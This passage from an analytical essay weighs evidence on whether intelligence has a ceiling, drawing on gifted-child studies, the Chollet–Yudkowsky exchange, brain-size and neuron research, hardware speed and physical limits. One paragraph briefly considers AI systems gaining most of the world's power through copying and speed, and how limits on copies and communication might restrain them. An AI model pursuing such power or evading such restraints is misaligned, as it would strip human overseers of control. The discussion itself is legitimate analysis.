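Many people believe in an ability threshold, a level above which more ability makes no difference. In 2005, 79 academics signed a letter to the journal *Science* saying there was little evidence that people with the very highest test scores have better scientific careers.

The usual example is a study that the psychologist Lewis Terman began in the 1920s. None of the 1,528 children he selected for their very high IQs won a Nobel Prize. His team had also tested William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, who both later won the prize in physics, but turned them down because their scores were too low. Nautilus magazine adds that James Watson and Richard Feynman, also Nobel winners, scored too low to join Mensa, a society for people with IQ scores in the top 2%.

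Warne, Larsen and Clark (2020), in *Low base rates and a high IQ selection threshold*, simulated Terman's selection from 168,000 candidates. They found he was unlikely to pick a future Nobel winner, mainly because winners are rare and his IQ cutoff was high.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose that two of the 168,000 would win, and that each child Terman selected was 30 times as likely to win as each child he didn't. He would still miss both winners 61% of the time. If the selected children had no advantage, he would miss both 98% of the time. The likelihood ratio in favour of no advantage is therefore only about 1.6, so this often-cited study is weak evidence that the selected children had no advantage.

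Terman's test was also highly verbal, and a single score can easily miss people whose main strength is in something the test doesn't measure. Lubinski and Benbow are confident that a mathematics test would have identified both physicists. They also report on 563 SMPY children who took tests of spatial ability as well as the SAT. By age 48, 160 of them had published research or obtained a patent. Their mathematical and verbal scores explained 10.5% of the variation in which kind of work they did, and spatial ability explained another 7.5%.

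### How a strong effect can look weak

Even if achievement rises steadily with ability, the link between them will look weak in a study of able people, an effect statisticians call range restriction. Suppose that ability has a correlation of 0.5 with achievement in the whole population, and so explains 25% of the variation. On the bell curve, ability varies much less among the top 1% than in the whole population, with a standard deviation of about 0.31 instead of 1. Among them the correlation falls to about 0.18, and ability explains only 3% of the variation, though each extra unit of ability still brings as much achievement as before. To find a threshold above which ability stops paying off, researchers have to look at how much achievement rises with each step in ability, which they can't reliably infer from a low correlation.

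Lubinski and Benbow argue that a fair test of the threshold needs an exam hard enough to separate people within the top 1%, a large sample, rare achievements as outcomes, and enough time for careers to develop. Studies that lack these features can easily appear to show a threshold when none exists.

A well-known Swedish study has some of these problems. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, compared the wages of 59,000 men with their scores on a military conscription test. Average ability rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly worse than the men just below them. But the test had only nine grades, and about 15% of the men were in the top two, according to a 2023 post on the blog Wash Park Prophet. Its grades were therefore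 too coarse to distinguish a man in the top 1% of ability from one in the top 0.01%.

The Swedish study also measures how able the high earners are, but testing for a threshold requires measuring how much the most able people earn. In a country where ability always raised pay but a lottery made a few people extremely rich, the richest people would be mostly lottery winners of ordinary ability. Keuschnigg and colleagues themselves think luck and family background probably explain much of the highest pay, as the University of Amsterdam (2023) reported.

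Bernt Bratsberg, Ole Rogeberg and Marko Terviö then studied over 350,000 men in each of Finland and Norway. According to their abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), ability rose most steeply among the top earners and earnings rose most steeply among the most able, the opposite of the Swedish pattern. The human mind is unlikely to have a threshold in Sweden but not in neighbouring countries, so the Swedish plateau probably comes from the data or the labour market.

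### Schooling, opportunity and prizes

Children who do well on the SAT at 12 may also have richer parents and better schools, and a high score can get them into special programmes. If these advantages contributed to their later success, ability would account for less of it than it appears to, a problem called confounding.

Comparing people with the same level of education helps separate the effect of ability from the effect of education. *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* covers 1,586 people from the top 1% in ability and groups them by highest degree: bachelor's, master's or doctorate. Within each group, those with higher childhood scores were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication. But people with the same degree can still differ in ambition and family money, and Lubinski and Benbow say that exceptional scientific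 careers require exceptional commitment.

The best evidence on both ability and opportunity comes from the International Mathematical Olympiad, where high-school students try to solve six hard problems for up to 42 points. Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, traced all 4,710 people whose last Olympiad was between 1981 and 2000. According to the University of Bath's summary of the research, also titled *Invisible Geniuses*, each extra point was associated with 2.6% more mathematics publications and 4.5% more citations over a lifetime. A gold medallist was fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, as someone with a doctorate from one of the ten best departments.

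Agarwal and Gaule tested whether winning a medal itself creates opportunities by comparing contestants who narrowly won one with others who narrowly missed. Gaulé (2018), an early draft of the paper, concludes that the link reflects talent and not a boost from early success. "Talent" here means skill at solving problems as a teenager, whether innate or gained through practice.

Opportunity also mattered a lot. Contestants from low-income countries published 34% fewer papers and received 56% fewer citations than contestants from rich countries who had the same score. If the 2.6% increase per point compounds, a 34% loss equals about 16 points, more than a third of the scale. Greater ability still helped among some of the best young mathematicians in the world, but coming from a poor country could offset a very large difference in ability.

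Some of these achievements are also poor measures of what ability adds to the world, because their number is limited. The International Mathematical Union awards at most four Fields Medals every four years, and that limit would stay the same if every mathematician became twice as able. The same is largely true of professorships at the best universities. Medals and professorships show that more able people tend to win competitions, but only their work, such as proofs and inventions, shows whether they also get more done.

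These studies can't show what happens beyond the human range. On the bell curve, 1 in 10,000 is about 3.7 SD above average, well below the 6.3 SD expected of the best person alive. Lubinski and Benbow's data therefore don't reach far enough to support their claim that more ability is always better if other things are equal. The benefits could keep growing up to 3.7 SD and stop at 7. The SMPY and Olympiad results are strong evidence that extra ability doesn't stop helping at an IQ of 120 or 130, but they are hardly evidence against a threshold just above von Neumann's level.

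### Chollet's argument from people with very high IQs

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning software Keras, argued in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, that our surroundings, not our brains, now limit what we can do. If brains mattered most, he wrote, the rare people with extremely high IQs would solve seemingly unsolvable problems and take over the world, but in practice they don't. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have known one language with fewer than 5,000 words and would never have learned to read. Chollet thought that most human intelligence is in books, tools and institutions. He concluded that civilisation as a whole will build superhuman AI, and that no single mind, human or artificial, will be able to design one better than itself.

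Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (MIRI, 2017) disputes the claim that brilliant people don't have exceptional effects by quoting the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's response: "von Neumann? Newton? Einstein?" The SMPY results suggest that Chollet is half right. Children at the 1 in 10,000 level are many times more likely than other people to become inventors or researchers, and one SMPY participant won a Fields Medal at 31. But most children at that level never obtain a patent.

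Yudkowsky mainly answers that even geniuses are too similar to the rest of us to test the claim. Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger than average or 10,000 times faster. He also could not have had a complicated mental faculty that other people lack. If such a faculty needed ten genes, each carried by half the population, only about 1 person in 1,000 would have all ten. The faculty would appear too rarely for natural selection to favour the separate genes much, so complicated faculties evolve only when nearly everyone already has most of the parts.

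Von Neumann would have been about as impressive as he was whether or not a brain 100 times larger could do extraordinary things. Chollet's observation is therefore about equally likely in either case, which gives it a likelihood ratio close to 1. The absence of people more than 7 standard deviations above the mean is weak evidence about the ceiling for much the same reason.

Yudkowsky also asks why the same reasoning would not apply to chimpanzees. The cleverest chimpanzee has never built a rocket, but people have walked on the Moon. Chollet could reply that thousands of years of accumulated culture got people there, and that a person raised in the jungle would be "but a hairless ape". But chimpanzees raised in human homes have had access to much of that culture and learned very little of it. Culture multiplies what a brain can do, but only if the brain can absorb it. Similarly, in the Olympiad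 results, a higher score and coming from a richer country were both associated with producing more mathematics.

Yudkowsky responds to the claim that our surroundings are the bottleneck by asking whether technology will therefore be no more advanced in 100 years. If it will be more advanced, our surroundings already contain opportunities we haven't used. These may open up only one after another, but a faster mind could still go through them faster. This is a good reply when the next step takes thought, but a poor one when the step is slow for other reasons, as with a ten-year clinical trial.

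Chollet also denied that general intelligence exists. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no problem-solving method beats random chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replies that most of those possible problems have no pattern, whereas the real world is full of patterns. His example is a rule for predicting coin tosses. After M heads and N tails, the rule puts the chance of heads on the next toss at

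(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

so after 150 heads and 75 tails it gives about 67%. The rule soon learns the bias of any coin and loses very little if the coin is fair. But if the tosses strictly alternate between heads and tails, it stays near 50%, while a person spots the pattern and gets every toss right. The person is a more general predictor than the rule, and nothing in the theorem prevents another mind from being more general than the person.

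Yudkowsky disputes the view that only civilisation can do the most difficult work. He cites a chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, beat thousands of people who chose their moves together online with advice from four strong players. He takes this as a sign that human groups combine their brains inefficiently. But one game is weak evidence, and chess suits a single mind unusually well, unlike designing and manufacturing a modern computer chip, which nobody could do alone.

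Chollet's strongest point may be that science seems to advance at a steady pace even though it now has many more researchers and better tools. Yudkowsky broadly agrees about recent decades but blames bureaucracy, which he would not expect to slow down a single artificial mind. Research cited by Agarwal and Gaule gives Chollet some support, as it found that productivity per researcher had fallen sharply across several industries. If productivity fell because the easy discoveries have already been made, a better mind would face the same problem, although it might find more of the remaining discoveries easy.

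### Can clever people make anyone cleverer?

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang made a different argument from human ability in a 2021 *New Yorker* article, *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*. In a passage quoted by The Intrinsic Perspective, he points out that many people have an IQ of 130 and a few have one of 160, but none of them has been able to raise another person's IQ from 70 to 100 or make animals more intelligent. Because even the smartest people can't do these things, which seem easier, he sees little reason to expect a machine to make itself smarter than we are.

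One answer is that a brain is unusually hard to improve. A surgeon can't copy it, rewire the copy and see whether it works better, and an experiment on how children develop takes many years. Programmers can copy, change and test software in hours or weeks. They have made programs more capable for decades without being able to raise anyone's IQ by 30 points, so skill at improving one is a poor guide to skill at improving the other. Chalmers makes the same point more generally when he distinguishes extendible from non-extendible methods.

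Chiang's premise also needs qualifying. Adding iodine to salt has prevented a great deal of intellectual disability, because a shortage of iodine before birth harms the developing brain. Iodine prevents damage and doesn't improve a healthy brain, but the treatment did come from scientists who understood a mechanism. Chiang's argument is also weaker when applied to AI systems, because they are easier to copy and alter than brains.

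The neuroscientist Erik Hoel, who writes The Intrinsic Perspective, doesn't accept Chiang's argument but reaches a similar conclusion from the "no free lunch" theorem. Hoel compares superintelligence to an organism that hunts better than orcas, multiplies faster than bacteria and survives heat better than microbes around deep-sea vents. He argues that we can define such a creature but evolution could never produce it, because an adaptation to one environment is usually a handicap in another. One of Hoel's readers replied that people are better than lizards at a very wide range of problems. Trade-offs must begin somewhere, but there is no evidence that they begin at the human level. In a later note, Hoel stands by the principle but admits that single AI systems now do well at many tasks, and he expects human-level general AI within his lifetime.

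### Would the same surroundings limit a faster mind?

Chollet groups together limits on thinking itself and limits that come from experiments, institutions or luck, though these would affect artificial minds in different ways.

| What holds a person back | One mind that thinks 1,000 times faster | 1,000 copies at human speed |
|---|---|---|
| Learning what others already know | Much less of a limit | Less of a limit if they divide up the subjects |
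| Working out a difficult idea | Much less of a limit, if the mind can reach the idea at all | Less of a limit if the problem splits into parts |
| Slow experiments | Almost the same, apart from better planning | Less of a limit if they have enough laboratories |
| Permits, committees and customers | Almost the same | Almost the same |
| Bad luck in choosing what to work on | Less of a limit, because there is time for more attempts | Less of a limit if the copies try different things |

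Yudkowsky guesses that if AI researchers could think 1,000 times faster but had only ordinary computers for their experiments, progress might be 50 times faster. Even that requires a strong assumption, that experiments and other things faster thought can't shorten would take less than 2% of the time research takes now. Yudkowsky expects the researchers to meet that limit by choosing smaller experiments that finish sooner. That would work for some questions, but the largest AI models take weeks or months to train, and a researcher who needs to know how one of them behaves has to wait.

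Copies of an artificial mind would escape some of the limits that people are born into. An Olympiad contestant from a poor country may never meet a good supervisor, but engineers can run a program in any data centre and give every copy the same library and colleagues. Large numbers of copies would also weaken Chollet's argument about civilisation. He credits its achievements to billions of brains that have accumulated knowledge over thousands of years. A large population of fast minds could do the same in much less time, at least in subjects such as mathematics, where researchers rarely have to wait for experiments.

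## What brains show about size and speed

A computer can have far more parts than a brain and run them much faster, but that helps only if size and speed make a mind more capable. Brains provide some evidence about size, because brain size varies a little between people and enormously between species.

### Brain volume and test scores

People with larger brains do slightly better on intelligence tests. A 1991 study of brain scans from 40 college students reported a correlation of 0.51 between brain volume and IQ, but larger studies have since found a much weaker link. In *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022) combined 194 samples, with more than 26,000 people, and found a correlation of 0.24. When they repeated the analysis with hundreds of reasonable choices about which samples to include and how to combine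 them, the results ranged from 0.10 to 0.37. Among healthy people, the correlation was 0.31 for the tests that best measure general ability and 0.19 for tests rated one grade lower.

Journals tend to publish striking results, which can inflate an average of published studies. Nave, Jung and colleagues (2018), in *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?*, avoided this problem by registering their analysis in advance and running it on a single sample of 13,608 British adults, who had two minutes to answer 13 reasoning questions. After adjusting for sex, age, height and ancestry, they found a correlation of 0.19 between brain volume and test score, which would be about 0.25 if such a short test were perfectly reliable. An extra 100 cm³ of brain volume was associated with a score 0.14 SD higher, or about 2 IQ points.

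The larger brain may not have caused the higher score. Nave and colleagues point out that people with larger brains might have had better schools or health care, and that using a brain may change its anatomy. *Mendelian randomization suggests that head circumference, but not birth weight and length* uses genetic variants that affect the size of a baby's head to test for a causal link. Children inherit these variants from their parents at random, which makes the study a little like a randomised experiment. The variants for larger heads were associated with better test scores, which supports a causal link unless the variants also improve the brain in some other way.

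Brain size is clearly not the only thing that matters for intelligence. Men have larger brains than women on average, but their average test scores differ very little or not at all. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* suggests that other features of the brain's structure and connections make up for the difference in volume.

### What a modest correlation can show

A correlation of 0.24 means that brain volume accounts for only about 6% of the variation in test scores. A much larger brain could still help a lot, because the correlation only reflects differences within the human range. Similarly, if every car had an engine between 1.5 and 1.6 litres, engine size would explain very little about which cars were fastest, but a six-litre engine could still make a car much faster.

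Human brains also vary little in size. The figures from Nave and colleagues imply that one SD of brain volume is about 140 cm³. Doubling an average brain would add roughly 1,400 cm³, or 10 SD. If the trend continued that far, an average person's score would rise by about 1.9 SD, or 29 IQ points. That would put them in the top 3%, but still far below von Neumann.

There is little reason to trust this figure, since nobody has a brain 10 SD larger than average. In the British sample, the link already seemed weaker, or even absent, among people with unusually large or small brains. On the other hand, the trend comes from brains that differ in size but share the same basic design, and a brain designed to be large might make better use of the extra tissue. So the human data make it plausible that a somewhat larger brain would help, but they are very limited evidence about a brain ten times the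 size.

### Elephants and whales

Some species have brains much larger than ours. A cow's brain is over 100 times larger than a mouse's, but the cow is no cleverer, according to Douglas Fox's *The limits of intelligence* in Scientific American. Larger bodies have more skin to monitor and more muscle to control, so biologists often compare an animal's brain with the size they would expect for its body. By this measure, the human brain is 7.5 times larger than expected, a bottlenose dolphin's is 5.3 times larger, and an ox's is half the expected size. But capuchin monkeys score higher than the great apes, even though the great apes behave more flexibly.

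The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel argues that the number of neurons is what matters, particularly in the cerebral cortex, the outer layer that handles most complex thought. To count them, her team grinds brain tissue into a uniform soup of cell nuclei, counts the nuclei in small samples, and uses an antibody to identify the ones from neurons.

Primates do well on this measure because their neurons stay small even in species with larger brains. A primate species with twice the brain mass of another has roughly twice as many neurons, whereas a rodent species with twice the brain mass has only about 60% more. Fox reports that a rodent with as many neurons as a person would need a brain weighing 45 kg.

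| Species | Brain mass | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.4 kg | 86 billion | About 16 billion |
| African elephant | 4.6 kg | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Minke whale | 2.7 kg | 57 billion | 3.2 billion, or 12.8 billion in an earlier study |
| Long-finned pilot whale | 3.1 to 4.6 kg | No count | 37.2 billion, or a predicted 3 billion |

*The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports that an elephant has three times as many neurons as a person, but that 97.5% of them are in the cerebellum, which is at the back of the brain and helps control movement. The extra neurons may have more to do with controlling the trunk, or with very low-pitched calls, than with reasoning.

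The whale evidence is harder to interpret because researchers disagree about the neuron counts. Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, examined ten pilot whales and concluded that they have almost twice as many cortical neurons as people. They counted about 200 neurons per whale under a microscope, in small, randomly chosen pieces of cortex, and scaled up. Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, think this sample is far too small, because neuron density varies across the brain. They instead dissolved half the brain of a minke whale and got only a quarter of an earlier estimate for that species. They expect the pilot whale's true number to be around 3 billion. But their count comes from a single whale, and the elephant study also used only one animal.

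If the low counts are right, people have more cortical neurons than any of these larger-brained animals, which fits the idea that more neurons make an animal cleverer. If the high count is right, pilot whales have far more neurons than people do but no technology, though an animal without hands could hardly build it, however clever it was.

The number of neurons also can't be the whole explanation. *The uniqueness of the human brain* compares three studies of the human cortex, and in each one the person with the most neurons had about twice as many as the person with the fewest. That difference is as large as the average difference between people and gorillas. Elephants and whales show that a large brain need not be clever, but we can't infer from them what would happen if somebody enlarged a human brain without changing its design.

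### What a larger brain would cost

According to Fox, the most obvious drawback of a larger brain is the energy it needs. The brain makes up 2% of our body weight but uses 20% of the calories we burn at rest, and in newborns it uses 65%. A brain with twice the volume would need roughly another 350 kilocalories a day. That is the equivalent of one extra sandwich now, but it would have been a serious burden for our ancestors. A brain twice as long, wide and high would have eight times the volume and need more energy than the whole body now uses at rest.

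Signals would also take longer to cross a brain with doubled dimensions. A signal travelling at 10 metres per second takes 15 milliseconds to cover 15 cm of axon, the long fibre that connects one neuron to others. In the larger brain, it would have to cover 30 cm, which would take 30 milliseconds at the same speed.

To get back to 15 milliseconds, the signal has to travel twice as fast. The physicist Vijay Balasubramanian told Fox that doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use but makes its signals only about 40% faster. Since 1.4 × 1.4 is about 2, the axon has to be four times as wide. It is also twice as long, so it uses 8 times as much energy and takes up 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 times as much space. If the number of long axons also grows eightfold, to match the number of neurons, the wiring takes up 256 times its original volume in a brain only eight times as large. In axons with thick insulation,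 speed rises almost in proportion to width, but the wiring would still take up 64 times its original volume.

Large brains avoid this by having slower signals and fewer long connections. They group neurons that work together into modules. Hofman (2014), in *Evolution of the human brain*, explains that the folding of the cortex also makes the brain smaller and faster than it could otherwise be. But saving on wiring has a drawback. Fox describes two studies from 2009 in which people with more direct connections between brain areas had higher IQs or better working memory.

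The alternative is to make neurons smaller so that more fit into the same space, but noise limits how small they can be. Neurons produce their signals with ion channels, tiny valves that heat can open at random. A thick axon has so many channels that one opening by accident makes no difference, but in an axon thinner than about 150 to 200 nanometres, it can set off a false signal. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and his colleagues calculated that the thinnest axons in the brain probably already fire by accident about six times a second, and that slightly thinner ones would do so more than 100 times a second. Stiffer channels would open by accident less often, but they would take more energy to open.

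Laughlin expects diminishing returns rather than a hard limit, and none of this evidence implies a limit just above the human level. A brain with twice our volume would be only 26% wider, so the 15-millisecond signal would take 19 milliseconds, a delay worth accepting if the extra neurons were useful. But the calculations make it doubtful that a brain made of neurons could be hundreds of times larger than ours and still work as one fast mind.

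### Which of these limits apply to computers

| Limit | Where it comes from | Does it apply to a computer? |
|---|---|---|
| The birth canal and the food supply | Skulls and metabolism | No, though a computer needs a building and a power station |
| Signals of about 10 metres per second | Axons | No, signals in optical fibre are about 20 million times faster |
| False signals in thin axons | Ion channels | Not in this form, though very small transistors have a similar problem |
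| Delay over long distances, waste heat, and the energy cost of reliability | Physics | Yes, but at very different sizes and speeds |

A signal takes 15 milliseconds to cross a brain. In that time, light in an optical fibre travels about 3,000 km, so a computer the size of a small continent could send signals from one side to the other as quickly as a brain does.

Transistors face the same trade-off between energy and noise as ion channels. When Fox wrote in 2011, the newest ones measured 22 nanometres, and he expected that at about 10 nanometres a single stray atom of boron would make them unpredictable. But engineers, unlike evolution, can replace a design that has reached its limit. So the argument that brains are near a limit applies mostly to neurons, and it gives little reason to expect machines to reach a limit at the same level.

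### Faster parts and faster minds

Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that a digital mind could think 10,000 times faster than a person, assuming that transistors have to switch 1,000 times in sequence to do the work of one neural spike. They explain the 1,000 in If Anyone Builds It by imagining that hundreds of transistors represent how strongly a single neuron is firing. They then suppose that the signal meets 999 influences along its path, each changing it in a way that depends on the one before, so the transistors have to switch 1,000 times in a row. They consider this assumption generous to the brain.

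The estimate covers only passing a signal on, not computing whether a neuron should fire, although Yudkowsky and Soares would be surprised if that computation took well over a thousand sequential steps. If it took 9,000, the speed-up would fall to a factor of 1,000. The estimate also assumes that every neuron has its own circuitry, so that the whole brain can update at once.

In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, the engineer Jacob Cannell estimates that a brain stores about 10 terabytes and carries out about 100 trillion operations a second at its synapses, the connections between neurons. A high-end AI chip of the time held 100 gigabytes and could fetch about a trillion values a second from its memory. On those figures, it would take 100 chips to store the contents of a brain, and together they would think at about human speed, even though their transistors switch some ten million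 times as often as a neuron fires.

Nearly all the speed advantage disappears because a chip has far fewer circuits than a brain has synapses, so it has to use each circuit repeatedly. Faster components therefore lead to a faster mind only if there are enough of them. To think 10,000 times faster than a person, the machine would need a million such chips exchanging data quickly enough to work as one. The two estimates don't conflict, because Yudkowsky and Soares are describing what physics allows and Cannell is describing what people could buy.

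Cannell also disputes Yudkowsky's argument about serial computation. A fast serial machine can imitate many slow parts by simulating them in turn, but slow parts can't speed up a calculation in which each step depends on the one before. Yudkowsky concludes that a good enough builder could produce general intelligence with fewer total operations than the brain uses. Cannell replies that a chip with 100 billion transistors wastes nearly all of them if it does one thing at a time, and that this is why the most successful AI systems run on highly parallel chips.

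How much serial speed helps depends on the task. A person recognises a face in about half a second, which leaves time for only about 50 neural spikes in a row, so the brain must do most of that work in parallel, and serial speed offers little advantage. In long arithmetic, each step depends on earlier ones, and even a cheap calculator is far faster than we are. Nobody knows how much of a mathematician's or an engineer's thinking resembles face recognition and how much resembles arithmetic.

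### Are we just clever enough to build a civilisation?

A popular argument for the possibility of minds smarter than ours is that humans are about as unintelligent as a species can be and still build a civilisation, because otherwise our ancestors would have built one sooner. If so, we are the first design that worked, which is rarely the best one.

The dates only partly support this. People with brains about as large as ours have existed for roughly 300,000 years, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago, and cities came later. For most of that time, something other than brain size was holding people back, perhaps the climate, small populations or a lack of earlier inventions to build on.

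The delay was short by evolutionary standards, though. Our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in volume over the previous three million years. At that average rate, they would have grown only about 12% in 300,000 years. This supports the earlier suggestion that the typical person is not far above the minimum that civilisation requires.

The dates are weak evidence about the upper limit of intelligence, however, because we would expect roughly the same dates whether the best possible mind were slightly better than ours or a thousand times better. Even the fact that brains stopped growing is ambiguous, because difficult births and scarce food could have stopped them long before greater intelligence became impossible.

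In *New report*, a summary of his 2013 paper on the intelligence explosion, Yudkowsky draws on fossils showing that our ancestors' brains kept growing. A larger brain needs more food, so selection should enlarge it only while the benefit of the extra volume outweighs the need for extra food. He infers that extra volume was becoming more and more useful, presumably because the brain's wiring was improving. He thinks most of the difference between us and *Australopithecus*, an early relative with a brain about a third the size of ours, was probably an improvement in this "software".

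If he is right, our ancestors were not running into diminishing returns as they approached the human level. But brains would also have grown if they had become easier to feed, for example because people learned to cook. And selection favors those with more surviving children, who need not be better at physics.

### Was language a single step?

People often cite the gap between humans and other animals as the main evidence that intelligence can vary enormously. In *How Smart Are Humans?*, the AI researcher Joar Skalse suggests that language might explain most of this gap. Suppose humans are only about 1.5 times as intelligent as other primates, but they alone can use complex language. They could then share ideas and build on the knowledge of earlier generations, and after thousands of years they might reach the Moon. Skalse thinks we might then get "AI geniuses, but not AI gods", because a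 species gains language only once and AI could not repeat the jump.

Skalse first supported this with stories of children who grew up among animals and seemed no better than animals at solving problems. That evidence is weak. Genie, the best-known documented case of a child who missed out on language, spent her first 13 years in isolation, but she also suffered severe abuse, which could have harmed her development by itself. Skalse later clarified that the argument doesn't depend on such cases, only on the claim that language is a huge advantage whatever else a species can do, so that orangutans with language might eventually outcompete humans without it.

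That claim weakens the usual inference from spaceflight. If language plus a modest gain in intelligence would have produced rockets about as reliably as a vast gain in intelligence, we can't tell from rockets which of the two happened. The human cortex has only about twice as many neurons as a gorilla's, which fits Skalse's account fairly well but also fits the opposite account, in which doubling the neurons makes an enormous difference.

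One objection is that language can't be neatly separated from intelligence, because people also use it to think, plan and leave themselves notes. A commenter asked whether a monkey with perfect language but no other improvement could learn calculus. Evidence from chimpanzees raised in human homes suggests it could not, although they never had perfect language. Skalse replies that animals may be able to solve more problems than we think, but can't be motivated to study.

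Another reply is that sharing knowledge does set humans apart, but AI would be far better at it, and language would be a crude early method by comparison. Training a student to the level of an exceptional scientist takes decades, and most attempts fail. A program can be copied in minutes with all its knowledge, and two programs might even merge, which would avoid the misunderstandings that come with speech.

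Skalse agrees that copying and speed would give AI systems most of the power in the world if nobody restrained them. The remaining disagreement is about where their advantage would come from. If it came from numbers and speed, people could limit it by controlling how many copies run, how much memory they have and whether they can talk to one another. A single mind of overwhelming intelligence would be much harder to control.

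A third critic argued that people are bad at intellectual work even by their own standards. For example, a 2000 paper in *Nature* described the benefits of ReLU, a very simple function that determines how strongly an artificial neuron responds. AI researchers ignored the paper for about a decade, then rediscovered the idea, and by 2015 it was dominant. A mind that could read and remember the whole literature might have saved them those years. Skalse answers that any mind with limited computing power has to skim most of what it reads, so even the best possible one would sometimes miss things that look obvious afterwards. That is true, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if the best possible reader missed as much as we do.

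Even if Skalse is right about the past, the conclusion about AI follows only if language was the last gain of its kind. Before language evolved, an observer could not have told from the behaviour of apes that such a gain was possible.

### How efficient is the brain?

Cannell argues for a different kind of limit, on how much a mind can get out of its hardware. A design is Pareto-efficient if nobody can improve it in one respect without making it worse in another. A car can be close to Pareto-efficient even though it is far slower than light, because making it faster would make it less safe, shorten its range or raise its price. Cannell thinks the brain is close to Pareto-efficient too.

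Yudkowsky says the brain uses about half a million times more energy than thermodynamics requires. He contrasts the brain with ATP synthase, the molecular machine that makes the cell's fuel, which is nearly 100% efficient but has been evolving for over 1.5 billion years. The capacity for general reasoning is much younger, so he expects the brain's "software" to be less than 1% efficient.

Cannell doesn't dispute that the brain is far from the thermodynamic limit, but denies that anyone could build a practical machine close to that limit. By Cannell's figures, a brain uses about 10 watts to perform 100 trillion synaptic operations a second, or a tenth of a trillionth of a joule for each. A millionfold improvement in efficiency would leave about one electronvolt per operation, which Cannell considers too little for ordinary computing to be reliable. Exotic machines might work with that little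 energy, but only by being much larger, slower or more fragile.

The argument about software is weaker. Cannell points out that similar neural circuits evolved in several distantly related groups of animals, and that AI researchers later arrived at neural networks too. Fox likewise reports that circuits for vision, smell and navigation share one basic arrangement in honeybees, octopuses, crows and mammals. This is good evidence that neural networks are a good way to see, smell and navigate, but much weaker evidence about how best to prove theorems or design engines, which only one of those lineages has done.

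Cannell mainly argues against the idea that an AI system could become vastly more capable within days. Efficiency matters a great deal to that question, since nobody can build thousands of data centres in a week. It matters much less to how capable a mind could eventually become. On Cannell's figures, a 100-megawatt data centre uses as much power as ten million brains. Even if it were only as efficient as a brain, it could support ten million minds like ours, or perhaps one mind with ten million times the resources, if anyone knew how to make a single mind use them.

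## Limits from physics, computability and complexity

Engineers can keep building data centres for a long time, but some limits apply to any mind, whatever it is made of. Genewein and colleagues list several, including the speed of light and the existence of problems that no computer can solve. If one of these limits lay just above John von Neumann's level of ability, no mind could go far beyond the human range.

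### What physics allows

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the least energy a computer must use to erase one bit, the smallest unit of information. After an erasure, a memory cell that held either 0 or 1 is in the same state whichever it held before. Thermodynamics doesn't allow that difference to vanish without trace, so it has to leave the machine as heat. The minimum is

k × T × ln 2

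where T is the temperature in kelvins and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At body temperature, 310 K, it comes to about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

By Cannell's figures, the brain uses 10 watts and performs 10¹⁴ synaptic operations a second. That power would be enough to erase 3.4 × 10²¹ bits a second, or 34 million bits for each synaptic operation. The brain therefore uses 34 million times the minimum energy if each operation has to erase only one bit, or 34,000 times the minimum if each has to erase a thousand. Yudkowsky's estimate of half a million times lies between the two. Many people put the brain's power use at 20 watts, which would double these ratios.

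A computer that never erased information could in principle avoid Landauer's limit, but Cannell argues that a fast and reliable machine needs much more energy than that minimum.

Two other limits are further from being reached. In 1962, Hans-Joachim Bremermann calculated that a kilogram of matter can process at most about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second. E = mc² gives the energy in that mass, and in quantum physics a system's energy limits how quickly it can change from one distinguishable state to another. Jacob Bekenstein later found the most information that a region of a given size and energy can hold.

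| Limit | What it restricts | Maximum | Brain, on Cannell's figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer | Bits erased per second at 10 watts | 3 × 10²¹ | 10¹⁴ synaptic operations |
| Bremermann | Bits processed per second by 1.4 kg of matter | 2 × 10⁵⁰ | 10¹⁴ synaptic operations |
| Bekenstein | Bits stored in 1.4 kg of matter the size of a brain | 2.5 × 10⁴² | 8 × 10¹³ bits (10 terabytes) |

Nobody could build a useful machine near Bremermann's or Bekenstein's limit. To reach Bremermann's limit, a computer would have to compute with all the energy in its mass, and even a hydrogen bomb releases less than 1% of the energy in its own mass. An object that reached Bekenstein's limit would be a black hole.

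None of these limits would hold hardware anywhere near the level of the brain. But ability may not grow in proportion to hardware, and a factor of 34 million is only about 25 doublings. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to predict from their list of limits whether a superintelligence could do a particular thing, such as cure ageing.

### A score for every possible mind

To put a ceiling on ability itself, someone first has to define ability for minds of every kind. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who are also co-authors of *From AGI to ASI*, proposed a definition in 2007. An agent's Legg-Hutter score is its average reward over all computable tasks, meaning all tasks that a computer could simulate, with simpler tasks weighted more:

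score = Σ 2⁻ᴷ × V

Here V is the reward the agent can expect on a task, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the task, and Σ means adding up the results for all tasks. A task with a 10-bit program has a weight of about 1 in 1,000, and a task with a 20-bit program has a weight of about 1 in a million. Raising V from 0 to 1 on the 20-bit task therefore adds no more to the score than raising it by 0.001 on the 10-bit task.

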